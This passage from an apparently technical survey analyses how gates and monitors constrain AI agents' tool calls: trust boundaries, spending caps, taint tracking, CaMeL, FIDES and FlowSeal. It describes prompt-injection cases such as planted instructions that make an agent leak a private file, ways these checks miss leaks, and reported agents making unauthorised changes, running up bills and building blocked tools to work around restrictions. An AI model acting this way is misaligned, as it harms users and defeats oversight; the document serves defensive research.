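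A code change can also have effects outside the boundary when its destination is inside. `git commit` saves the change on the assistant's machine, and `git push` sends it to the company's repository, both of which are inside the boundary. But many companies automatically publish changes to a repository's main branch on a public website. Trofimov and Novikov observe that a call that is one step for the caller may start a whole workflow of unknown depth in the service that receives it.

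The company can declare the main branch outside the boundary, so that pushing to it counts as publishing. This is more reliable than having the gate search the repository for deployment instructions, which the hosting service may keep elsewhere. The declaration works only if whoever configures the gate knows how deployment works and updates the boundary when deployment changes.

The boundary can also shift during a task. If the assistant gives a client access to a folder, the gate can flag that call from its arguments. But every file the assistant later saves there also reaches the client, although each save looks internal. The gate therefore has to record the first call and treat the folder as external from then on.

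### Useful calls outside, harmful calls inside

Office tasks often require writing to outsiders. In one task in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the agent must answer a client's urgent complaint. The user explicitly requested this reply, which crosses the boundary. Four of the 11 models also added an unrequested comment to an internal support ticket. A gate that blocked external effects would stop the reply but allow the comment. POLAR made the same kind of error when it blocked retail customers' returns.

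Asking a person is less damaging than blocking, but it still has a cost. The benchmark's creators instructed three models to stop and ask before any external change, and before changing anything the user had not named. They compared the results with ordinary runs on 115 of the harder tasks:

| Model | Runs with an unauthorised external change | Runs with any unauthorised change | Runs that met the user's goal |
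|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% → 0.0% | 18.3% → 5.2% | 95.7% → 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.7% → 3.5% | 25.2% → 12.2% | 93.9% → 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 14.8% → 1.7% | 24.3% → 7.0% | 97.4% → 84.3% |

External errors almost disappeared, but the share of goals completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of that drop probably comes from the benchmark, which does not simulate the conversation after the agent asks a question. In an office, the question would interrupt the employee, but the employee would answer and the task would continue. The instruction also depended on the models following it, whereas a gate would enforce it.

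In the same benchmark, the 11 models tested, all older than the best current ones, made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Only 170 of the 421 unauthorised changes were visible outside the workspace, so a boundary flag that caught every external change would still have missed the other 251, or about 60%. These figures count breaches of authorisation and do not measure harm. Many of the internal changes may have been trivial, and a single external one, such as an email to the wrong customer, can be serious.

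Whether a call crosses the boundary also does not show whether it is harmful. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which harmful and harmless requests often call for the same tools. The monitor's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.591, compared with 0.949 on their own synthetic plans. They attribute the gap to intent, which the structure of a plan does not reveal.

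Moving the boundary trades one error for the other. The table shows four calls by the office assistant under three possible boundaries:

| Call | Around the assistant's machine | Around the company | Around the company and approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the supplier that the invoice is paid | Crosses | Crosses | Inside |
| Email the salary list to a colleague who may not see it | Crosses | Inside | Inside |
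| Email the customer list to a competitor | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| Delete the accounts folder on the machine | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The narrowest boundary catches both leaks, but it also interrupts the message to the supplier and every email to a colleague. The widest allows the supplier's message but also lets the salary list through. A company could reduce this conflict by declaring several boundaries, such as one around the payroll team for salary data and another around the whole company for everything else. Adding boundaries would not catch the deletion, because it stays inside all of them.

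## Spending of money, compute and other resources

Spending is the easiest of the five proxies to compute. A transfer's arguments include its amount, and cloud services and model providers meter what an agent uses, so the gate doesn't have to interpret text or predict anyone's behavior.

### A running total and a cap

Policy P2 limits how much the office assistant can transfer to any one recipient in a day. Let s(k, w) be the amount already transferred to recipient k on day w, and let c be the cap. The gate allows a transfer of v to k on day w if

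s(k, w) + v ≤ c,

and then adds v to s(k, w). With a cap of 500 euros, five calls would go as follows:

| Call | Day | Total before | Total with this call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to supplier A | Monday | 0 | 300 | Allow |
| 250 to supplier A | Monday | 300 | 550 | Block |
| 200 to supplier A | Monday | 300 | 500 | Allow |
| 400 to supplier B | Monday | 0 | 400 | Allow |
| 250 to supplier A | Tuesday | 0 | 250 | Allow |

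The blocked call leaves the total at 300, so a smaller transfer can still fit within the limit. Ray stores a separate total for each recipient and day, so supplier A gets a new counter on Tuesday and the gate never has to reset or reduce one. The gate must also reject negative amounts, since a transfer of −400 would otherwise make room for another 400.

### Checking whether a rule can ever block anything

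A mistyped spending rule may never block a call. For example, a rule that blocks transfers only when the day's total is both above 5,000 and below 500 can never apply, because no total satisfies both conditions. Ray calls a policy *nontrivial* if at least one finite sequence of calls would violate it, and asks whether an algorithm can check this before deployment.

The answer is yes for per-recipient counters that only grow, if each rule compares a counter only with fixed numbers. Ray's algorithm uses memory polynomial in the length of the rules, although it may take a very long time in the worst case. It works because a total that has passed the cap can never come back down, so the algorithm can treat all totals above the cap as one value. With a cap of 500 whole euros, it considers only 502 values. It also needs to examine only one recipient, however many the assistant pays, because no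 recipient's counter affects another's.

The question becomes undecidable if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether either is zero, because that is enough to simulate any computer program. Ray converts a program into a policy that has a violation exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that checked every such policy would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

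A gate can still enforce these rules, since it only has to update the counters and test each call, but a checking tool is no longer guaranteed to be able to determine whether a rule will ever apply. Refunds can easily cause this problem, because subtracting them from the total seems natural. A safer design records refunds on a separate counter that only grows and doesn't add them back to the day's allowance. It also requires that no rule compare the two counters, as in "refunds may not exceed payments", because comparing growing counters can have the same effect as letting a counter shrink.

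### Runaway bills

Most documented overspending by agents involves repetition rather than a single extravagant purchase. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes a coding agent that got stuck reviewing the same data while its owner was travelling. OpenAI charged Albergotti $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, until the bill was just under $500. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* describes a similar case from a weekend coding session, in which the account topped up $1,000 at a time. Automatic top-ups remove the spending cap that a prepaid balance provides.

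Agents can run up larger bills before anyone checks on them. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An accounting agent at a financial company encountered a corrupted value, kept trying to fix it, and made over 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) documents an agent that set out to scan a hobbyists' computer network. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers) reports that this agent set up $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours.

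Wiggers also reports that cloud bills lag spending by about a day, so an alert based on the bill would have come too late in both cases. A gate has to estimate costs from the provider's prices.

Large bills can also come from stolen keys rather than an agent's mistake. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its cloud keys. A cap in the agency's own gate would not have helped, because the attackers could use the keys without going through it. Only a limit at the cloud provider applies to spending that bypasses the gate.

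*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 budget overruns that users reported in the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. The most expensive overrun cost one user about $2,150. The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently built software, but not how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having such reports.

### Budgets in agent runtimes

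A model call is harder to price than a transfer, because the provider charges for text that the model has not yet written. Khan compared several ways of limiting this cost:

| Method | When it stops the agent | Result in Khan's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on steps or turns | After a fixed number, whatever they cost | Spending of up to 14 times the cap |
| Check of the cost after each call | After the call that exceeds the cap | One call too many |
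| Reservation before each call | Before a call that might exceed the cap | No overspending |

The spending caps in the main comparison were about half a cent, so even one extra call mattered. An ordinary extra call would hardly affect a $50 budget, but one that sends a huge amount of text could still be expensive. Khan's catalogue includes a single call of up to 2 million tokens.

A reservation works like a hotel's hold on a credit card. The program computes the most that the call could cost from the length of the input and the maximum length of the output. It sets that amount aside, or refuses the call if too little is left, and releases the unused part afterwards. If every reservation rᵢ is at least the actual cost cᵢ, then for a budget B,

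Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ rᵢ ≤ B.

Khan's default estimates were 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5, so an agent near its limit may be refused calls it could afford. Asking the provider for an exact token count made the estimates nearly accurate but added one to two seconds per call.

The guarantee fails for models that reason before they answer, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover. For those models, Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning limits as the main control and reservations as a second layer.

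Companies also restrict what agents may spend money on. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* reports that the expense-management company Ramp bars the most capable models from certain tasks that run in a loop overnight, such as preparing a daily news briefing. The rule targets a common source of waste but doesn't limit total spending.

### Payment mandates

For purchases, the cap can be part of the payment system. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present signs the exact purchase. A user who will be away signs an open mandate containing constraints, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular purchase. AP2 requires the companies that process the payment to check the closed mandate against the open one in deterministic code,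 so a language model cannot bypass the check with persuasive text.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes constraints on the payee, the amount of each payment, the number of payments and the total budget. Under the budget constraint, as in P2, the requested amount plus all earlier payments must not exceed the maximum. But AP2 keeps one total for the whole mandate, whereas P2 keeps a separate total for each recipient and day.

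Enforcing a budget across several payments requires someone to keep a running total of spending. Farigate, a small vendor whose gate verifies AP2 mandates, states in its documentation that the gate records budget constraints but does not yet enforce them. A valid signature on a budget therefore doesn't prove that anyone is tracking spending against it.

The running total of spending also has to carry over when the mandate changes. At the payments company Dakota, raising a limit used to require cancelling the mandate and creating another, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now keeps the total, so if an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 limit and the owner raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

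### Harm below the cap

A payment can satisfy every limit and still be wrong. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study that attacked AP2 with planted instructions, notes that AP2's signatures do not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. For example, an agent misled by a false product review can buy the wrong item with a valid mandate.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money can go to the wrong recipients in this way. In its example, a payer approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Each has an original recipient and one approved alternative, and at most one payment may go to its alternative. The payer decides to send the payment of 12 to its alternative and the rest to their original recipients, but the payment service cannot yet verify that decision.

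The correct plan sends a payment of 12 to an alternative recipient and three payments of 4 to their original recipients, so a cap on the total sent to alternatives must be at least 12. An attacker who controls the agent can then send the 12 to its original recipient and the three payments of 4 to alternatives. This stays within the cap, but all 24 units go to the wrong people. A limit of one payment to an alternative reduces the worst case to 16 units, made up of the 12 and one payment of 4. No gate with the same information can do better, because the payments in that worst case could belong to another plan that the payer approved.

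Limiting both the number of payments and the amount spent reduces the damage more than limiting the amount alone, although neither limit can identify the wrong payment. Adding the limit on the number of payments reduced the worst-case loss by 16 to 17% in batches based on simulated bank payments, but by only 2.7% in another set of tests.

Per-recipient caps also allow an agent to split its spending. Under P2, an assistant that pays 500 euros to each of 20 new accounts moves 10,000 euros in a day without exceeding any cap. A second cap, on the agent's total spending, prevents this. Dakota offers both kinds and warns that confusing them is the most common way for a mandate to authorise more than its owner intended. Even with both, an agent can spread payments over many days.

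Some calls cost little now and much more later. A subscription may cost one euro for the first month and 50 euros a month after that, and the seller may collect the later payments without another tool call. A command that starts a cloud server costs nothing when the gate checks it, but the server is then billed by the hour until someone shuts it down. The gate can count the full commitment at the start, such as the hourly price multiplied by the longest permitted running time. This works only if the gate recognises the commitment and something enforces the shutdown at that time limit. The gate would not count a server started by `run_shell("./cleanup.sh")`.

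Sub-agents, which an agent creates to do part of its work, can overspend even when they share a budget. When Khan let parallel sub-agents check the same balance, they overspent in all 30 runs without a lock to make each one wait its turn, but never with one. Another solution is to give each sub-agent its own share of the budget.

Neither solution helps if a sub-agent uses an account that the counter doesn't cover. A cap at one cloud provider cannot limit the combined bill from several, and AP2's current specification doesn't cover how agents delegate mandates to each other. An agent may also stay within the cap but charge the wrong account, so that someone else pays. Red Hat gives the example of a $4,000 charge that was possible because the agent used one set of credentials across several environments.

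An agent can also use up other people's time, which measures of money and compute don't capture. If the assistant emails a ten-minute questionnaire to 500 employees, the emails cost almost nothing, but answering them all takes about 83 hours. The agent that tried to scan DN42 also submitted a proposed code change that somebody had to read. A gate can count messages or requests instead of money. Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, recommends limiting the rate of every action that changes something, with allowances that refill over time. Such a limit would restrict how many people the assistant can bother, but it would restrict urgent warnings as much as pointless surveys.

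### What a cap guarantees

A cap is still useful because it limits a loss even when the designer did not anticipate the cause, whether the agent is stuck in a loop, follows a planted instruction or has misunderstood its user. If an agent can spend at most C per day, a problem that lasts d days costs at most d × C in payments that the gate counts. The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so a hard limit of $1,000 would have stopped it after roughly 300 calls instead of 15,000. The limit would not have prevented all the harm, since the agent also disrupted live business transactions.

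A lower cap blocks more legitimate payments. If the March invoice is for 3,000 euros, a daily limit of 500 euros blocks it. Designers can reduce this problem by requiring human approval for larger payments. In an example from BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a purchasing agent can spend up to £2,000 but needs human approval above £500.

A false block can also go unnoticed. Dakota warns that the owner of a scheduled payment may not learn that it exceeds the budget until the due date, when the gate refuses it and the payee goes unpaid. Its system therefore reports how much of each allowance remains, so the agent or its owner can check before scheduling a payment.

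## Data exfiltration

An agent can leak data without spending money, so spending caps don't prevent exfiltration. To detect a leak, a gate needs information about where the protected data came from, how it moved through the agent, and whether the recipient is entitled to it. The tool call usually includes the recipient, but the source and path depend on what the agent did earlier.

Suppose the assistant proposes this call:

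`send_email("anna@supplier.example", "The figures are 3,900, 4,200 and 5,150.")`

The figures are probably the amounts on Anna's own March invoice if the assistant has just read that invoice, but they may be three employees' salaries if it has just read the salary file. The call is the same in both cases, and the trust-boundary flag has the same value because Anna is outside the company.

### Rules about the order of calls

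The simplest remedy is to forbid sending anything after reading a file. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* represents this rule as a machine with two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then rejects every attempt to send. The rule is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with one bit of memory. But the rule would also stop the assistant from telling a supplier that an invoice is paid, because the assistant had to read the invoice first.

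Waghmare and Sufi's session guard, described earlier, is a milder version that asks a person instead of blocking. Their replay covered 2,158 recorded runs, of which 949 contained a planted attack. The attack reached its goal in 47 of these, including the 29 with a traceable attack action discussed earlier. The table adds two rules to the earlier comparison:

| Rule for requesting approval | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
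|---|---|---|
| High-severity calls only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Separates reading from writing | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web requests counted as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

As the last row shows, the guard's 11 extra catches all depend on treating web requests as a way data could leave. They all occurred in the benchmark's simulated Slack workspace. In the banking and email tasks, the guard caught nothing that the read/write rule missed. The result is good evidence for watching web requests, but it doesn't show that remembering earlier reads helps in general.

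The guard added little intrusion only because the simpler read/write rule was already so intrusive. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without a request under the guard, compared with 118 under the read/write rule. Even with a list of approved destinations, the guard could not distinguish an email about the invoice from one about salaries once the assistant had read information about both.

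### Following data with labels

*Taint tracking* makes that distinction by attaching a label to data at its source and passing the label on to everything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version for tool-using agents. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. If a text combines x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

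readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The gate allows a call that sends text a to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(a).

Suppose the assistant works through four calls, starting from a request that anyone may read. The model sees every result, so the whole conversation carries a label as well:

| Call | Who may read the result | Who may read the conversation afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
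| Read the March invoice | Employee, accountant, supplier | Employee, accountant, supplier | Allow |
| Email the supplier: "Invoice received" | | Employee, accountant, supplier | Allow |
| Read the salary file | Employee, payroll manager | Employee | Allow |
| Email the supplier: "Invoice paid" | | Employee | Block |

After the third call, the assistant cannot email even the payroll manager, who may read the salaries but not the invoice. The gate does not use the text of the emails to make these decisions, so rewording a secret does not get it past the gate.

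Costa and colleagues also use an integrity label, which records whether data came from a trusted source. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result. A gate can then refuse consequential calls that untrusted text may have influenced, such as an email proposed after the agent read a stranger's web page. This check stops planted text from steering the agent, but on its own it lets a trusted request send protected data anywhere, on the assumption that the user intended it. The confidentiality check limits what an attacker can extract, but not what the attacker can make the agent do within those limits.

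### A language model in the path

The fourth call in the table is a false block, since "Invoice paid" reveals nothing about salaries. In an ordinary program, taint tracking could avoid this error by following each value from one variable to the next. But a language model writes each word based on the whole conversation, and nothing outside the model records which parts it used. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's output the combined label of everything it was shown.

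The alternative is to have a judge decide whether the output reveals anything protected. This permits "Invoice paid", but it gives up the guarantee because a judge can make mistakes. The judge in Claude Code, for example, missed 5.7% of synthetic exfiltration attempts. The labels can still help a judge by identifying which records to compare with the outgoing text. Ray proves that giving a judge more information never worsens the best attainable balance between misses and false blocks, provided that the gate's decisions don't change the calls it is tested on.

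Some systems avoid this choice by running the model again. Costa and colleagues cite a method that finds the parts of the conversation that mattered and regenerates the answer from those parts alone. If the salary file is not among them, the new answer doesn't need the file's label. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the overhead of these extra model calls among the main obstacles to using such methods in agents that must respond quickly.

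*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) measures how badly labels alone can perform. It presents 400 scenarios that test whether a program can detect that text from an untrusted source influenced a sensitive call. The baseline followed labels from one tool to the next. Such a rule also flags harmless work, because an agent that reads web pages and then writes a report uses the same sequence of tools whether or not the report contains anything bad from those pages. The baseline also missed a scenario in which a planted search result changed which tool the agent called, and the agent sent its findings to an outside address.

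NeuroTaint, a tool from Cai and colleagues, compares the meaning of a suspect source with the meaning of the outgoing text. If they do not match, it checks whether the agent would have made the call without that source. It scored an F1 of 0.928, against 0.522 for the baseline. Cai and colleagues designed the test scenarios around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for, so the gap would probably be smaller on other scenarios. NeuroTaint works on the log of a finished run, which is useful for an investigation but too late to block the call.

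### Why one run cannot reveal every leak

Security researchers have a precise definition of a system that leaks nothing. *Noninterference* requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders can observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, state it for a deterministic system with a set T of possible traces. For every trace t in T, there must be a trace t′ in T such that

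secret inputs of t′ = none, and public events of t′ = public events of t.

In other words, whatever outsiders saw, they could have seen the same if the system had never received a secret.

Suppose version A of the office assistant reads the payroll and then always writes to the supplier, "We will order in May." Version B also reads the payroll, but it writes that sentence only if the payroll is below 100,000 euros and otherwise writes, "We will order in June." When the payroll is 90,000 euros, both versions read the same file and send the same email, but only version B's email reveals something about the payroll.

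A gate that checks only this run has to treat the two versions alike, because they differ only in what each would have written with a different payroll. Allowing the email lets version B's leak through, and blocking it interferes with version A, which did nothing wrong.

Noninterference is therefore not a safety property, or any other property of single traces. Clarkson and Schneider call it a *hyperproperty*, a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. Schneider had already pointed out that gates cannot enforce noninterference exactly, because they can enforce only safety properties. Monitors described as preventing information flow enforce some stricter rule that implies noninterference, such as the ban on sending after reading.

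Comparing runs works in some cases. Clarkson and Schneider show that for certain forms of the requirement, two traces are enough to expose any violation, so a tester can run two copies of the system with different secrets and compare their outputs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys later methods, which also relate several executions to each other. For the office assistant, the second copy would need its own simulated bank and mail server, or it would pay every invoice a second time. The model's randomness also complicates the comparison, since two copies may write different emails even when the secrets are the same.

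Another approach is to analyse the program's code for what it would have done on other inputs. *Automata-based Confidentiality Monitoring* (Le Guernic, Banerjee and colleagues) combines such an analysis with monitoring of a single run. This suits an ordinary program, where the choice between May and June is a visible branch in the code, but in a language model that choice is hard to find in the weights.

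Exact noninterference would also forbid useful work. If the employee asks the assistant to email the total payroll to the company's tax adviser, the email has to depend on the salaries. *AgentSecBench* (2026) restates the definition for agents, adding a function that specifies the permitted leakage. Someone still has to write that function, and writing it for an office would raise many of the same difficulties as defining exfiltration.

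Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee called *explicit secrecy*. It covers data that moves directly into something outsiders can see, but not what outsiders can infer from which calls the agent makes or in what order. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would essentially require forbidding any publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret, which is the rule Schneider's two-state machine enforces. An enforceable rule must either block some harmless messages or miss some leaks.

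### CaMeL and FIDES

If the model never reads the protected text, its output does not need the label. Two designs from 2025 use this idea to separate the decision about which calls to make from the data that passes through those calls.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the planner never sees any tool output, while a quarantined model reads that output but makes no decisions. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The system then checks each tool call in the plan against rules about where the data came from, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025).

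For the request to pay the March invoice, the plan might be to read the file, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, make the transfer and email the supplier. A sentence hidden in the invoice cannot add a step that sends out the customer list, because the planner fixed the steps before the system opened the file. The hidden sentence can still corrupt the data, for example by making the quarantined model extract the wrong account number.

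A planner that cannot see what a file says has a problem when the next step depends on it. An assistant told to "do whatever is due today on my to-do list" cannot plan without seeing the list. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents under attack, and found that such *data-dependent* tasks make up 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

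Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, is more selective than a planner that sees nothing. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result with labels.
2. If the labels would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, the planner reads the result.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without opening it. The data keeps its own label, and the conversation keeps its old one.
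4. If the planner needs to know something about the contents, it can put a question to a quarantined model that has no tools. It can require the answer to take a limited form, such as yes or no.
5. Before each call, FIDES checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy.

With this design, the assistant could forward the salary file to the payroll manager as a sealed variable and still tell the supplier afterwards that the invoice is paid. For a task such as "create a calendar event if one of these emails asks for a meeting", the planner needs only a yes or no before it acts. FIDES labels that answer with its type, so a policy can allow a yes or no from an untrusted source but block free text.

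The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks, planner reads everything | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Labels and checks, untrusted results stay hidden | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

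FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four groups, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. It stopped every attack, whereas 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks but kept the variables, 21 attacks still succeeded, so the guarantee comes from the checks. The variables recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks.

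Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do better. But many of the failures were deliberate blocks, which a better model cannot remove. Several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids.

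The zero result is also stronger evidence that FIDES protects against planted instructions than that it protects secrets. In these tests, FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and the tests did not cover agents that leak data through their own poor judgment.

### Successors in 2026

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. A planted instruction causes the agent to read a private file and try to post the contents as a comment. The agent can read the file, but doing so marks the conversation as private, so the gate blocks the comment or requires a person to approve it.

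The feature treats results from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, whereas the Model Context Protocol assumes the worst about such tools. If a developer forgot to label the payroll database, every salary could leak. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. It also acknowledges that one untrusted item taints the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly removes it.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) covers a different attacker, an outsider who writes to a personal assistant and tries to talk it into disclosing someone's private information, without planting any instructions. Defences that tell the model to check for consent fail when the model doesn't recognise the conversation as a request for information, for instance because the outsider presents it as joint work on a shared document. One such approach drew out 52.2% of the protected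 items.

Their system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. Fixed rules determine whether the destination is allowed. When the outgoing text may contain protected data, a separate judge compares it with the protected records. The judge does not see the conversation, so the outsider has much less opportunity to influence it. The leak rate for the shared-document approach fell to 0.5%, and it stayed at or below 3.3% across all eight attacks that Shim and colleagues tried. FlowSeal scored 72.4% on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences.

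That is a much smaller loss than FIDES had, but the figures come from different tasks and models, and the two systems offer different protection. FlowSeal relies on a judge that can be wrong, and Shim and colleagues exclude planted instructions from the threats they consider. FIDES's guarantee doesn't depend on a judge, but enforcing it blocks more work.

Labels also have to persist between sessions. An assistant may save a confidential forecast to its long-term memory on Monday and put it in a report on Thursday. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, the baseline missed this flow because it discarded its labels between sessions. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) stores the labels with each memory entry and proves that this prevents a particular two-session attack. Its rule treats reading email as a source of taint and sending email as a restricted call. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent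 an assistant that has read its inbox from replying to any email in it.

### Paraphrased and inferred secrets

A gate that searches outgoing text for names or numbers misses a secret that has been paraphrased. In another of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent rewrites a confidential patient note in polished language for a research memo, which keeps the diagnosis but none of the original wording. Labels catch this leak if the gate marks everything the model writes. If a judge is allowed to clear the text, paraphrase becomes a problem again, because the judge has to recognise the secret by its meaning.

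Leaks through inference are harder to catch because the secret may never appear in any form. Shim and colleagues show that an agent can confirm which private records are genuine by what it declines to change. Before they added FlowSeal, this method leaked 34.7% of the protected items from an agent connected to real email and document services, despite an existing privacy check.

Small disclosures also add up. One yes-or-no answer about a salary reveals little, but the answers to 17 well-chosen questions can identify any whole number below 131,072. A policy that accepts each answer because it carries only one bit would let an agent disclose the whole salary over a series of answers. A gate could limit the total number of such answers about each record, much as it caps spending, but it would have to recognise which answers concern the same record.

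### Entitled recipients and changed permissions

A set of readers specifies who may see the data but not for what purpose. A manager may be entitled to know that Maria is on medical leave to plan the rota. If the assistant mentions the leave in a draft of Maria's performance review and sends it to the same manager, the check allows the email because the manager is a permitted reader, even though the leave doesn't belong in the review. Shim and colleagues point out that appropriate disclosure depends on who is asking, why, and their relationship to the person concerned. A fixed label captures only part of this. A company could add a purpose to each label, but the gate would then need to judge the purpose of every email.

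The reader sets may be wrong. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, but noted that someone may have shared it more widely. Leaving out these additional readers causes false blocks. An out-of-date list that still includes a former employee causes missed leaks.

Data can also reach an outsider through a call that doesn't contain it. If the assistant opens the salary folder to everyone with the link, the call contains only a folder name and a new setting, neither of which is secret. A gate that checks only the labels of the arguments would allow it. Adding someone to a mailing list or project team can likewise expose everything its members can see.

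To close this gap, a gate has to treat a permission change as sending the whole contents to the new readers. Let F be the set of files in the folder and N the people who gain access. The gate would allow the change only if

N ⊆ readers(f) for every file f in F.

As with the client's folder described earlier, the gate would also have to check every file that the assistant saves there later. FlowSeal's interception of share calls is a step toward this. The check is exact only if the gate can list every file and identify everyone who will gain access, which it can't do if anyone can forward the link. The safe choice is then to count everyone as N, which limits such links to folders that contain nothing protected.

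## Actions beyond what the user authorised

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to tidy the March folder. The assistant backs up the folder and then deletes a colleague's unfinished draft. The deletion is reversible, stays inside the company, spends no money and discloses nothing, so a gate that checks only the other four proxies would allow it. It is still a scope violation, because the employee never meant the assistant to touch a colleague's work.

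### Permission, instruction and consent

People use "authorised" for three different things. An agent's credentials permit certain calls, the user's messages ask for certain calls, and the user would accept certain calls if they knew exactly what each would do. Call these sets P, S and W. A call outside P fails whatever the gate does, so the scope violations that matter are the calls in

P \ W,

which the credentials permit but the user would not accept.

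A computer can determine exactly whether an action is within P, because the operating system or database looks up the account and the resource, then allows or denies the action. The agent that deleted PocketOS's backups stayed within P, because the deletion would otherwise have failed.

S is harder to evaluate because users write in ordinary language, and "tidy the March folder" doesn't list any files. Nobody records W. The user's messages are evidence about W, but S and W each contain actions that the other doesn't. An employee who asks the assistant to pay an invoice hasn't asked it to open the invoice, but would accept that. The same employee might ask it to delete an old folder without knowing that the folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts.

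The call itself cannot settle the matter. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that the same action, such as issuing a refund, can be acceptable or forbidden depending on authorisation. Designers therefore use stand-ins for S and W that a program can check:

| Stand-in | What the gate checks | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Named targets | Whether the user's messages contain the file, job or recipient | "Cancel my job" names no job |
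| Resources the agent created | Whether the gate's record shows the agent creating them | A colleague may have started using the file since |
| The project directory | Whether the path lies inside the folder the user opened | The folder may contain other people's work |

Simple versions of these checks produce many false alarms. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analysed 22 runs in which its rules wrongly reported a violation. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in free text, but the list of approved recipients did not reflect this.

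Another approach is to predict from the task description which permissions the agent will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found that one permission label often covers two actions with different risks, and no classifier can separate them. For example, a permission to push code may cover both a private branch and the branch the company publishes.

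### What enforced permissions cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) used 89 command-line tasks to measure the downside of enforcing P exactly. It tested 12 models, each inside an agent program, under three policies. The loosest gave the agent full administrator rights, the next made it an ordinary user, and the strictest also limited network access to an approved list and made most of the file system read-only. Linux enforced the limits, so they didn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

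Under the strictest policy, every model's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, and its average cost rose by 21.4%.

The policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. On the other 82, the average success rate still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs of two tasks and traced almost all of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from source.

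They measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but not how much harm the restrictions prevented. A workaround that stays within P may be exactly what the user wants, or it may defeat the purpose of the restriction, and the operating system cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Overeager-Gen

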